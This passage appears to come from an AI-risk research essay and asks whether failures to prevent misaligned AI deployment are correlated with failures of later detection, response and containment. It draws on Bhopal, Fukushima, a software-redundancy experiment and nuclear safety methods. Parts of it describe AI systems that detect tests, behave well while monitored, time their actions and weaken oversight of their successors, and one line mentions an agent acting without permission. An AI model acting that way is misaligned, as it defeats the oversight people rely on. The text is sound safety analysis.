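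The experimental evidence is thinner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-person race. In each round, a "safe" choice moved a player forward 1 step and an "unsafe" choice 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose "unsafe" after their opponent had. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. The game offered a single choice between safe and unsafe development, so it can't show whether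 people under pressure cut testing, monitoring or both.

Racing could weaken or strengthen containment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the severity of a loss of control depends partly on how critical the systems around the AI are, what it can access and what it has permission to do. Commercial and strategic pressures influence where developers deploy it. A company in a hurry might give an agent access to its whole codebase because restrictions slow the agent down. But a company that fears its rivals may also secure its network to stop them stealing its models, and some of those security measures would help contain a misaligned system. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that racing weakens detection and response, but to leave its effect on containment open until someone has examined the particular company's security.

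Somebody outside the company will find that hard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analyzes AI systems that developers use internally, doesn't include a full risk assessment because that would require operational data that isn't public.

### Weak safety culture and poor oversight

Suppose a tester at a company where managers dislike bad news finds that a model behaves differently when it seems to detect that it is being tested. She softens her report, or her boss leaves it out of the release meeting, and the company deploys the model. Three months later, a colleague in security notices odd network traffic from the same model. He has the same boss, and reporting the traffic would now also mean saying that the release was a mistake, so the same reluctance to report bad news that led to the deployment also delays the response.

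Kroll and colleagues say the common preconditions of disaster include cultures of "no bad news" and the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a fault because nothing has gone wrong yet. Both can affect the defenses. For example, an operator who has dismissed fifty strange alerts will probably dismiss the next one.

Formal roles for dissenters may not help much. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the dissent as a procedural exercise, and they argue that critics need protected channels and real influence over decisions. To judge whether culture connects the two failures, an analyst should therefore ask whether the same managers can overrule both a tester who opposes a release and an engineer who wants to shut the system down. If the security team can shut it down without their approval, culture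 affects the response much less.

Poor government oversight works in a similar way. A regulator without technical staff can't check a developer's claims before release, and after an incident it can't tell which systems are affected or what to order the developer to do. *SoK* (2026), a review of how advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, treats the capacity to respond as a preventive control as well as a means of recovery, because poor inventories of AI systems, unclear authority and unprepared staff also leave an organization more exposed before an incident. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) adds that overloaded public bodies take longer to detect and respond to incidents, and that investigators can't trace a breach to its source when nobody clearly owns the system.

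Independent monitors might fill the gap, but *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control from public information, warns that they will depend on the companies they monitor unless they have long-term funding from outside the industry. If they do depend on those companies, a developer that discourages criticism of its releases could also weaken the monitors that might notice a failure.

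Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a hazard can remain after it is detected if nobody has the authority to intervene. They also note that enforced permissions and automatic containment can stop some harmful actions without anyone identifying them. Poor oversight should therefore affect response most, and affect containment less if the containment is built into the system.

The regulator that checks AI releases may not be the body that handles emergencies. If a country has a weak AI regulator but a capable cybersecurity agency with its own powers and staff, poor oversight makes a misaligned deployment more likely but has little effect on the emergency response. The test therefore has to be applied to each institution separately rather than to "government" as a whole.

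### Technical causes

Unlike a company's culture, the difficulty of alignment affects every developer. If alignment turns out to be harder than expected, more misaligned systems would be deployed. Some defenses would also be weaker, because developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, and a monitor trained with the same methods may have the same faults. Responding to a misaligned system could also take longer, since retraining might not fix it. Defenses such as segmenting networks and revoking passwords depend much less on how hard alignment is.

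This partly answers Carlsmith's doubt that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how well society responds. He may well be right about laws and emergency plans, but the difficulty of alignment is directly connected to how well AI monitors and retraining work.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. In its example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

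Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. One condition is that developers won't or can't bear the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that comes with a technique. "Emergent misalignment" occurs when training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. An X means the technique is vulnerable to the condition, and a question mark means they were unsure.

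| Technique | Unpaid safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging work is no easier than doing it | Dangerous generalization from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (people rate outputs) | | X | X | | X | X | X |
| AI feedback (an AI rates outputs) | | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Weak-to-strong (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI) | | X | X | X | X | X | X |
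| Debate (AIs argue before a human judge) | ? | X | | X | X | X | X |
| Representation engineering (editing a model's internal concepts) | | | X | | | | X |
| Scientist AI (explains and predicts, has no goals of its own) | X | ? | | ? | | | |
| Iterated amplification (a person splits hard tasks into easy ones) | X | | | | | | X |

The safety tax indirectly affects all the other columns. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have a low safety tax, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but a higher tax. A developer under pressure will choose from the low-tax techniques, so its layers of protection will tend to fail together. Even if it adds representation engineering, the fourth low-tax technique, all four are vulnerable to early deception and dangerous generalization.

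Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their text and table disagree in places. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. The text also counts extreme capability gains as a weakness of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark. More importantly for the two-path test, they cover only techniques for training and designing a system, and set aside monitoring and other controls that limit harm after training has failed. Their table is therefore evidence that several attempts to prevent a misaligned deployment can fail together, but it doesn't show whether the downstream defenses fail with them.

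Deception may make testing and monitoring fail together, because a system that can recognize a test and behave well during it can probably also recognize monitoring and behave well while watched. Such a system can also choose when to act, which a failing mechanical part can't do. If two defenses are rarely weak at the same time, a system that waits for such a time will face both at their weakest.

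EleutherAI, a research organization, has built a mathematical model of a related process, in which AI systems do a growing share of building and supervising their successors. Some of this work is "uncooperative", meaning that it makes later systems harder to oversee and correct. Uncooperative work makes the next system more likely to be uncooperative too, and it weakens the supervision meant to catch this. Both effects are built into the model, so it isn't evidence that they exist, but it illustrates how they might interact. With EleutherAI's central settings, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of all AI labor in AI development, above the somewhat arbitrary danger line of 10%. Halving the rate at which cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones would bring it just under that line.

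The correlation between tests and later monitoring is probably far from perfect. EleutherAI's model predicts that newer audits of an old AI system will find more misbehavior than the original audits did, and its researchers found some support for this in Anthropic's published documents about its models. So a system that passes its release tests may still fail a better test a year later, though this helps only if someone runs that test and has time to act on the result.

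### Who deploys the misaligned system

Even if no single cause affects the whole industry, developers differ in how careful they are, and one that deploys a misaligned AI is probably less careful than average, and so more likely to have weak defenses. The arithmetic for this *selection effect* is the same as in the racing and careful cases, but applied to individual companies.

The correlation created by developer carelessness has limits. A careless developer's own monitoring and network security are probably worse than average, but a government agency or cloud provider that responds from outside may treat all developers alike. The careless developer may also have a weaker AI system, which would be easier to stop.

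The model by Armstrong and colleagues contains a counterexample. When each team knows only its own capability, the more capable teams are also safer, because they don't need to skimp on safety to win. Only the winner deploys, so the team that deploys tends to be more capable, and therefore safer, than average. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the average safety level is 0.50 for all teams and 0.67 for winners. For winners that cause a disaster, it is 0.50, the same as for all teams. With five teams, winners that cause a disaster are safer than the average team, at 0.33 compared with 0.20.

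Fernández Domingos and Han found the opposite in their experiment, where winners tended to have made more unsafe choices than losers. That makes sense, since unsafe choices were faster and the game did not build in differences in skill between players. An analyst therefore needs to judge what puts a developer ahead. The first company to deploy a powerful system may be more careful than its rivals if the lead comes mostly from talent and money, but the selection effect is at full strength if the lead comes mostly from cutting corners. The selection effect is also stronger if many companies deploy similar systems at about the same time, because a company can then cause harm without first getting ahead of its rivals.

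### Causes that push the other way

**Strong safeguards that encourage risk.** A developer that trusts its monitoring may release a system it would otherwise hold back. This would be an example of *risk compensation*, or the Peltzman effect, the tendency to take more risk in response to a safety measure. A 2000 review by Hedlund, summarized in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found this effect in some settings and not in others, depending on how visible the measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behavior, and how much control they have. AI developers seem to meet all four conditions, since their managers know what safeguards they have, often believe in them, profit from earlier releases, and decide when to release. But most of the research concerns people's own injuries and health, while AI developers impose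 much of the risk on others.

Regulation could create the same pattern by design. Gan describes a scenario in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Suppose the cap is 1% and two equally weighted companies are both exactly at it. One company's defenses fail 10% of the time, so it can accept a 10% chance of a misaligned deployment, while the other's fail 50% of the time, so it can accept only a 2% chance. Multiplying the average chance of a misaligned deployment by the average defense failure rate gives 6% × 30% = 1.8%, almost double the true risk of 1%.

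This effect would dominate if developers or regulators based release decisions on the strength of the defenses and measured that strength well. If they overestimate it, developers take the extra risk without the protection. In the worst case, the most overconfident developers have the weakest defenses, and the correlation becomes positive again.

**Early incidents may strengthen defenses.** If serious failures lead to recalls and new laws, as Carlsmith suggests they could, defenses may end up strongest where misaligned deployments are most common. Kroll and colleagues mention the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", which supports this idea, though the improvement it describes comes after the disaster.

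This effect outweighs the other causes only if the early failures are visible, frequent and small enough to survive, and people have time to act on them. EleutherAI's results are mixed on visibility. Uncooperative systems usually fail to hide all the warning signs, but every good path in the model has a bad one that looks almost the same. Gan's baseline assumes that three quarters of the hazard in an 18-month takeoff falls in the last three months, so a government that needs a year to respond to an incident would be too late. Small incidents can also have the reverse effect when nothing terrible follows, because people get used to them.

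**Rivals that check one another.** Capable competitors in a race have a motive to watch each other. A rival might spot a dangerous system, publish the evidence or lend its own AI tools to the response. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that detection needs several parties because no single party sees all the signs of harm, which may be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and businesses that build on a model. If competition provides those extra observers, detection in the racing case could be better than internal monitoring alone would suggest.

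But rivals can only check what they can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical model of AI competition, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a delay, because firms often keep their strongest systems private. Gan reports a related result from a model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also mentions proposals to sustain US-China cooperation by threatening to sabotage a rival's project. Such threats would act as a kind of check, but they could also make companies and governments more secretive. Mutual checking would outweigh the pressure to race only if rivals could inspect one another's internal systems, or at least share incident reports quickly, and had some way to get a dangerous system shut down.

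Centralizing AI development in a single careful project might make deployment of a misaligned system very rare, but it could also weaken the defenses against one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams because fewer teams usually means more precautions. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be able to use safer techniques that private companies avoid for fear of falling behind. But if the project does deploy a misaligned system, there may be no rival with comparable expertise, no independent monitor with access and no agency that understands the system.

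Suppose a centralized project and a competitive industry are equally likely. The project has a 2% chance of a misaligned deployment, and its defenses would fail 60% of the time. The industry has a 10% chance, and its defenses would fail 30% of the time. The overall risk is 1.2% for the project and 3% for the industry, so the project is safer even though its defenses are twice as likely to fail. The average of the two risks is 2.1%, but multiplying the average chance of a misaligned deployment (6%) by the average failure rate (45%) gives 2.7%.

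Whether centralization produces a negative correlation depends on how people set up the project. If the project keeps its work secret and investigates its own incidents, the negative correlation could be strong. If a separate body has access to the systems and the power to shut them down, centralization could reduce both the probability of misaligned deployment and the probability of weak defenses. Competition would then raise both, and the correlation would be positive again.

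## Evidence that prevention and response fail together

No misaligned AI deployment has yet ended in catastrophe, so there are no records of how often detection, response and containment fail after such a deployment. Other industries have had disasters in which prevention and response both failed, and two computer scientists counted how often supposedly independent programs failed at the same time. There is much less evidence about AI companies themselves.

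### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC) at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. MIC is a toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The temperature and pressure in the tank rose, a safety valve opened shortly after midnight, and more than 40 tons of MIC escaped into the poor neighborhoods around the plant. Many residents ran out of their homes into the gas. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports close to 3,800 immediate deaths, while *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, reports about 2,000 early deaths.

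The plant's owner, Union Carbide India Limited, had installed many safeguards. The table combines those two accounts with two sources from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the *Lessons Learned Database* and the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019).

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC cold so that any reaction stays slow | Out of service |
| High-temperature alarm | Warn operators of a reaction | Disconnected |
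| Pressure gauge | Warn operators of a reaction | Operators thought it was faulty and ignored it |
| Spare tank | Take MIC from a tank in trouble | Not empty |
| Scrubber | Neutralize escaping vapor | Not running, and too small for this release |
| Flare tower | Burn off escaping vapor | Out of service for about three months |
| Water curtain | Knock down gas in the open air | Corroded, and 10 meters high when the vent stack was 30 |
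| Emergency plan | Warn and treat residents | Operators hesitated over the siren, and hospitals didn't know what the gas was |

A single decision removed two of these safeguards. When the company took the refrigeration out of service, it also disconnected the high-temperature alarm, presumably because an alarm set for a cold tank would have sounded constantly. The reaction could then go faster, and the operators were less likely to notice it.

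Most of the other failures shared a background of financial trouble and poor management. The plant was unprofitable, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine. Its pesticide cost four times as much to make there as in the United States, and the company had decided to close the plant. The accident happened during the last production run. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, attributes the loss of the plant's many defenses to inadequate maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure. The National Research Council treats management flaws as a root cause and finds signs of them in both the equipment failures and the poor emergency response. Managers had cut staff and been slow to act on problems that inspectors found. Outside oversight was also weak, because local officials knew about some of the problems but feared losing a large employer.

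These conditions make average reliability figures misleading. Suppose a plant has four safeguards and each is out of service for three months of the year. If the outages fall at random, all four are out together about 0.4% of the time, or a day and a half per year. If managers let all four lapse in the same three months because the plant is about to close, the plant has none of them for 91 days. An inspector who recorded only the annual availability of each safeguard would get the same figures in both cases.

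The evidence that bad management weakened many defenses is strong, but the evidence that it also let the water in is only suggestive. HSE says the point of entry is unknown and that poor maintenance or modification practices "may have contributed". IChemE notes that workers routinely flushed the vent pipes with water to clear deposits, which suggests one possible route.

Some of the defenses would have failed even under good management. A well-maintained water curtain would still have been 20 meters too short, and a working scrubber would still have been too small. These design faults made a catastrophe more likely after any large leak, but they didn't make the defenses worse at the times when leaks were most likely. In the covariance formula, they raise the average of q without adding to the covariance.

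The nearest thing to a comparison group for Bhopal is Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, which had a similar design. One study that the National Research Council cites found that safety equipment and procedures at Bhopal were far below the standard at Institute. But Institute also had an accident in 1985. It had stopped production in response to Bhopal, and shortly after it restarted, a release of another chemical put about 100 people in the hospital.

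The Bhopal disaster eventually led to stronger defenses elsewhere. American chemical engineers set up a center for process safety in 1985, and in 1986 Congress passed a law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about local chemicals. The federal government issued a workplace standard for managing highly hazardous chemicals in 1992, eight years after the disaster. This supports the argument that failures lead to better defenses, but eight years is a long time if the next failure may come from a much more capable AI system.

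### Fukushima, 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 damaged two nuclear power stations on Japan's northeast coast, Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, both owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Only Daiichi had an accident of the highest severity on the international scale. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations interviewed 772 people, and its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) describes failures at every level of the response.

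| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Electric power at Daiichi's Unit 2 | Lost completely on March 11 |
| Emergency cooling at Unit 2 | Kept running, but operators could not control it |
| Emergency cooling at Unit 3 | Operators shut it down before preparing a replacement, and the reactor got no water for over six hours |
| Backup water from fire engines at Unit 2 | Not ready promptly |
| Off-site Center, the local base for the emergency response | Did not function |
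| National emergency headquarters | Leaders made major decisions away from the room where information arrived |
| Fukushima Prefecture's emergency center | Poor coordination delayed the rescue of patients at a hospital in the evacuation area |

The earthquake and tsunami were an obvious shared cause. They cut the power at Daiichi and made working conditions worse for the people trying to save the reactors. Bad planning was another. The government wrote its emergency manual assuming the Off-site Center would work, and had no good alternative when it didn't. The committee's list of major issues includes a lack of any "sense of crisis" at both TEPCO and the government, and a failure to consider several disasters striking together. Organizations that don't take severe accidents seriously will probably spend too little on both preventing them and rehearsing for them.

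Some mistakes in the response don't fit this explanation. Officials asked Prime Minister Naoto Kan to approve an emergency declaration at about 17:42 on the first day, but they couldn't answer his questions about the reactors and the law. He left for a meeting with party leaders, and the declaration came at 19:03. The next evening, Kan asked whether seawater might restart a nuclear reaction in Unit 1. None of the experts present answered him properly, and a TEPCO representative in the room phoned the plant to ask that seawater injection stop during the discussion. These look like the errors of people with too little information and time, and they could have happened even under a government that had done more to prevent the accident.

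The inquiry found that staff at Daini checked that each new source of water worked before switching to it, and arranged the next supply while the current one was still running. They also tracked the pressure and temperature in the suppression chamber, a part of the reactor's containment that would weaken the cooling if it overheated. At Daiichi's Unit 2, operators began drawing cooling water from this chamber at about 04:00 on March 12 but took no pressure or temperature readings there until about 04:30 on March 14.

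The same company ran both stations, so its general culture can't explain the difference between them. Daini still had outside power, and the committee thought this probably left its staff in a better psychological state. Even after allowing for the harder conditions at Daiichi, the committee judged the response there inappropriate.

The harder conditions matter a lot for a risk estimate because they mean that the accident itself weakened the response. This can happen without a shared cause. If a misaligned AI system disrupted the network that a company's security team used to communicate, the team would respond worse than it had in drills, however good the company's culture was. An estimator who measured the team's performance in drills would be using data from easier conditions, like those at Daini, to predict performance in harder ones, like those at Daiichi.

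### What an inquiry leaves out

Similar cases are easy to find. Leveson describes the Macondo oil-well blowout, where design and maintenance problems defeated the redundancy in the device meant to seal the well. Before an explosion at the Texas City refinery, alarms and level sensors weren't working, and a drum intended to catch the overflow was too small.

Kroll and colleagues give two examples with clearer links to both prevention and response. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, killed and injured several hospital patients in the 1980s. Overconfidence in its design contributed to the accidents and led people to discount reports of them. Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many of the safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8. It argued that the subsystem had already proved itself on a military tanker, but nobody told the pilots, who would have to respond if it went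 wrong, about important differences between the two versions.

Such examples can't show how common this pattern is. Major inquiries usually follow disasters in which every safeguard failed, because one working safeguard might have prevented the disaster. An inquiry will therefore find several failed safeguards even if they failed independently.

Finding that every safeguard failed in a disaster does not show whether safeguards tend to fail together. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 mishaps at factories with three safeguards each, every safeguard fails 10% of the time, and a disaster requires all three to fail. If they fail independently, there is about one disaster. But if a tenth of the mishaps happen at neglected factories, where each safeguard fails 64% of the time, and the rest at good factories, where each fails 4% of the time, the average failure rate is still 10% but there are about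 26 disasters. An investigator of any one disaster would find three failed safeguards in either case, and could tell the two cases apart only by also counting the mishaps that ended harmlessly.

Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators look for bad management after an accident, and most large organizations have some. The Bhopal evidence is less exposed to this bias than most because the flare tower had been out of service for months before anyone was looking for an explanation. It was what Rogero's MIRI essay calls a hidden failure, since a plant can keep making pesticide without a flare tower until there is a leak.

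Inquiries are more useful for finding errors in the inputs to a risk model. Kroll and colleagues point out that engineers often multiply failure probabilities that assume proper maintenance, and sometimes take them straight from the manufacturer. At Bhopal, such a calculation would have been wrong because the plant was no longer properly maintained. AI developers could make the same mistake if they measured how well a monitor detects misbehavior when it is switched on and fully staffed, but left out how often it is off or understaffed.

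### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

A proper count needs the harmless cases as well as the harmful ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) includes both. It reports a test of *N-version programming*, in which several people separately write a program to do the same job. The programs run side by side, and if their answers differ, the majority answer is used.

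The method's supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, so that two would almost never fail on the same input. Engineers had already used pairs of programs to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals in Sweden. Someone even suggested that companies could buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists, since voting among them would make up for any lack of quality.

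Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

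Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times in one million tests. If failures were independent, the failure rates in the paper would imply about 126. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. Three or more programs failed together 704 times, while independence would predict about once in two million tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

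A program that rarely fails overall can still fail often on the inputs where another program fails. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936 of the million inputs, or about 0.09%. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323, and Program 20 failed on every one of those. Using Program 20 to catch Program 8's errors would therefore have provided no protection.

Other pairs came much closer to independence. Program 6 failed 1,149 times but shared no more than 30 of those failures with the 18 Irvine programs combined, compared with about 17 expected under independence. An average correlation across many safeguards can therefore hide which pairs back each other up well and which provide no useful backup.

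The extra programs still helped. One program alone failed about 700 times in a million, while two programs picked at random failed together about 13 times in a million. Adding a second program therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 54, compared with the factor of about 1,400 predicted by multiplying the average rates. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence predicts, and said explicitly that they had not shown it to be useless.

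One reason they suggest for the shared failures is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee had put this idea into mathematical form in 1985. In their model, each input has a difficulty θ, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

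P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

This is the covariance formula with the same quantity in place of both p and q. Suppose no program fails on 999 of every 1,000 inputs, and half of all programs fail on the remaining one. A single program then fails on 0.05% of inputs. Squaring that rate implies that both of two programs fail on one input in four million, but the true rate is one in 4,000. This happens even if the programmers work carefully and don't copy each other, because the same input is hard for both programs.

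Because a variance can't be negative, independence is the best possible result in this model, and it occurs only if all inputs are equally hard. That conclusion may not hold for AI, because testing a system before release and containing it afterwards are different tasks. Systems that are hard to test could be easy to contain, which would make the covariance negative. The model fits better where both safeguards do nearly the same job, such as when tests and monitors both look for deception.

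Knight and Leveson's other explanation is that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. A compiler or a test is perhaps more likely to catch a fault that only one programmer would make than a misconception that many people share. If so, safeguards could fail in more similar ways after testing than before. Similarly, an AI company that fixes all the misbehavior its tests can find could be left with the misbehavior its staff don't know how to look for, and the monitors they built may miss it too.

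Programs that contain the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but the fault made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. In another case, two programmers forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. One program failed on 231 inputs as a result, and the other failed on 37 of those same inputs. To find out whether a weakness shared by several safeguards matters, someone has to check when each safeguard fails as well as why.

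The result is about small programs, mostly by students with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson say it may not extend to other applications. It was also controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accuse some supporters of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work. Butler and Finelli don't depend on this one experiment when they argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. They add that subjective arguments for independence aren't strong enough to replace experimental evidence.

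Nobody can run enough realistic trials to check an estimate that AI defenses fail together once in a million times. The figure has to come from multiplying the larger failure probabilities of individual defenses, which assumes that the defenses fail independently, the point in question.

### Ratings of nine AI companies

The best test for AI would check whether companies that assess their systems badly before release also respond badly to incidents. If they do, the two probabilities should be positively correlated. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to providing the data. The institute, a nonprofit, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas, though not every expert graded every area.

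None of the six areas is devoted to incident response. How companies dealt with major safety incidents is one of nine indicators in "Current Harms", which also covers privacy, watermarks and military use. Monitoring and control of AI systems inside the company is one of four indicators in "Existential Safety".

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
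| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| xAI | D- | F | F |
| Z.ai | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Converting the letter grades to the index's grade points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, gives a correlation of 0.60 between Risk Assessment and Current Harms. With only nine companies, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.1 to 0.9. Risk Assessment and Existential Safety have a correlation of 0.90, but six of the nine companies have an F in Existential Safety, so this figure mostly reflects the gap between the three leading companies and the other six.

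The grading could also produce a correlation by itself. Experts who grade a company in several areas may let their impression of one area affect their grades in the others. The evidence is mostly public, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor safety from poor transparency. A secretive company would therefore tend to get low grades in every area, even if it were good at responding to incidents. Four of the nine companies, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not return the institute's survey, and their overall grades are the four lowest.

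The reviewers' comments are more useful than the correlations, and they are mixed. xAI fits the expected pattern of weak prevention and weak response. Its pre-release assessment has "gaping holes", and it has no procedure connecting a breach of its own risk thresholds to deployment decisions. But reviewers credited Z.ai, a Chinese developer with an F in Risk Assessment, with some meaningful infrastructure for incident response and for reducing threats from internal deployment. Alibaba Cloud also has an F, and reviewers thought it had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. So two of the four companies with the worst assessment grade received some praise for their response. The praise is slight and based on limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the correlation among companies is close to 1.

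The reviewers also commented on who has the authority to stop a system. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without top executives' agreement, and reviewers found that the authority to stop a system was weak or missing at Meta and xAI as well. These are four of the five companies that have published safety frameworks. The same executives may therefore control both release and shutdown, though the index does not show how often they have overruled their safety staff.

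### Promises to pause

A promise to stop development when a system looks too dangerous can work as prevention, by keeping the system out of use, and as response, by halting further work after something has gone wrong. If companies keep the promise only under some conditions, those conditions affect the correlation between failures of prevention and failures of response.

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a commitment to pause unilaterally. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, whether the company would consider a pause depends partly on what its competitors are doing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found similar changes at other companies. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, Google DeepMind has in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety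 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have built anything durable to replace it.

There is a sensible case for these conditions, since a pause may achieve little if a careful company stops and a reckless one carries on. But a promise that depends on rivals is weakest in a race, which is where a misaligned deployment is most likely if the argument about race pressure is right. In the earlier example with careful and racing developers, suppose that careful ones would pause after a serious warning 90% of the time and racing ones 20%. The average would be 76% over all developers, but 32% among those that have just deployed a misaligned system.

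These policies are better evidence of the correlation's direction than of its size. The companies have put in writing that their promises depend on what competitors do, so nobody has to infer this from accidents in other industries. But nobody knows how firmly they would have kept the older promises. If a company would have abandoned an unconditional promise as soon as a rival caught up, the new wording describes a correlation that already existed.

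Anthropic and OpenAI have since come out in favor of being able to slow or halt work on the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind says he would back a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that the companies' proposals require several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Such an agreement would break the link between racing and weak response, since no company would lose ground by stopping. Until there is one, the statements don't commit any company to act first.

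Governments are one outside defense that can sometimes act quickly and without depending on a developer's willingness to stop. Within days of Anthropic's public release of Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended under export-control rules, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. But officials were reacting to a public product. They would find it much harder to stop a misaligned system that a company was using only internally, and outside testers may not have seen such a system either. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI has disclosed how its external testing relates to internal use, and it finished that testing only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

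## Modeling the dependence with separate cases and a shared cause

The simplest way to keep the correlation in an estimate is to sort misaligned deployments by the circumstances that produced them, give each group its own conditional ratio, and add up the results. Nuclear engineers sort reactor accidents the same way because the failures that damage a reactor's core often also disable the equipment that should keep the radioactivity in.

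### Plant damage states

A Level 1 analysis finds too many accident sequences that end in core damage to follow each one through Level 2. In *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes how analysts group the sequences into *plant damage states*, chosen so that Level 2 can treat all the accidents in a state the same way.

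A plant damage state describes the condition of the plant at the time of core damage, including the pressure in the cooling system, whether the plant has electric power, whether the containment's sprays and coolers work, and whether the containment building is intact and sealed. A Level 1 analysis may omit the containment's equipment, because some of it does nothing to prevent core damage. In that case, IAEA recommends extending the Level 1 model to include it, so that a power failure that stops both the core cooling and the containment coolers is counted as a failure of both.

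Level 2 then estimates the chance of a large release separately for each state:

frequency of large releases = sum over states of (frequency of the state × chance of a large release from that state)

In a *station blackout*, a nuclear plant loses all its alternating-current power, both from the grid and from its own emergency generators. This can damage the core, and it also weakens the containment. At Surry, an American plant, cooling water flows by gravity from a canal. The canal may drain during a blackout, and the containment then can't get rid of its heat. When the power comes back, operators have to refill the canal before the containment can be cooled. At another plant, Grand Gulf, operators could release pressure by venting the containment, but in the most common kind of blackout they would at first have no power to do so.

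The final version of the five-plant study, NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), estimated how often containment would fail early, when a release is most dangerous. The estimates are old and had wide uncertainty ranges when published.

| Plant and type of accident | Chance of early containment failure, given core damage |
|---|---|
| Surry, causes inside the plant | about 1% |
| Surry, earthquakes | about 8% |
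| Grand Gulf, short-term blackout | 50% |
| Grand Gulf, long-term blackout | 85% |

An earthquake strong enough to damage the core at Surry can also shift the heavy parts of the cooling system and damage the containment. Fires there hardly raised the figure, so an analyst who had grouped fires and earthquakes as "external events" would have been wrong about both.

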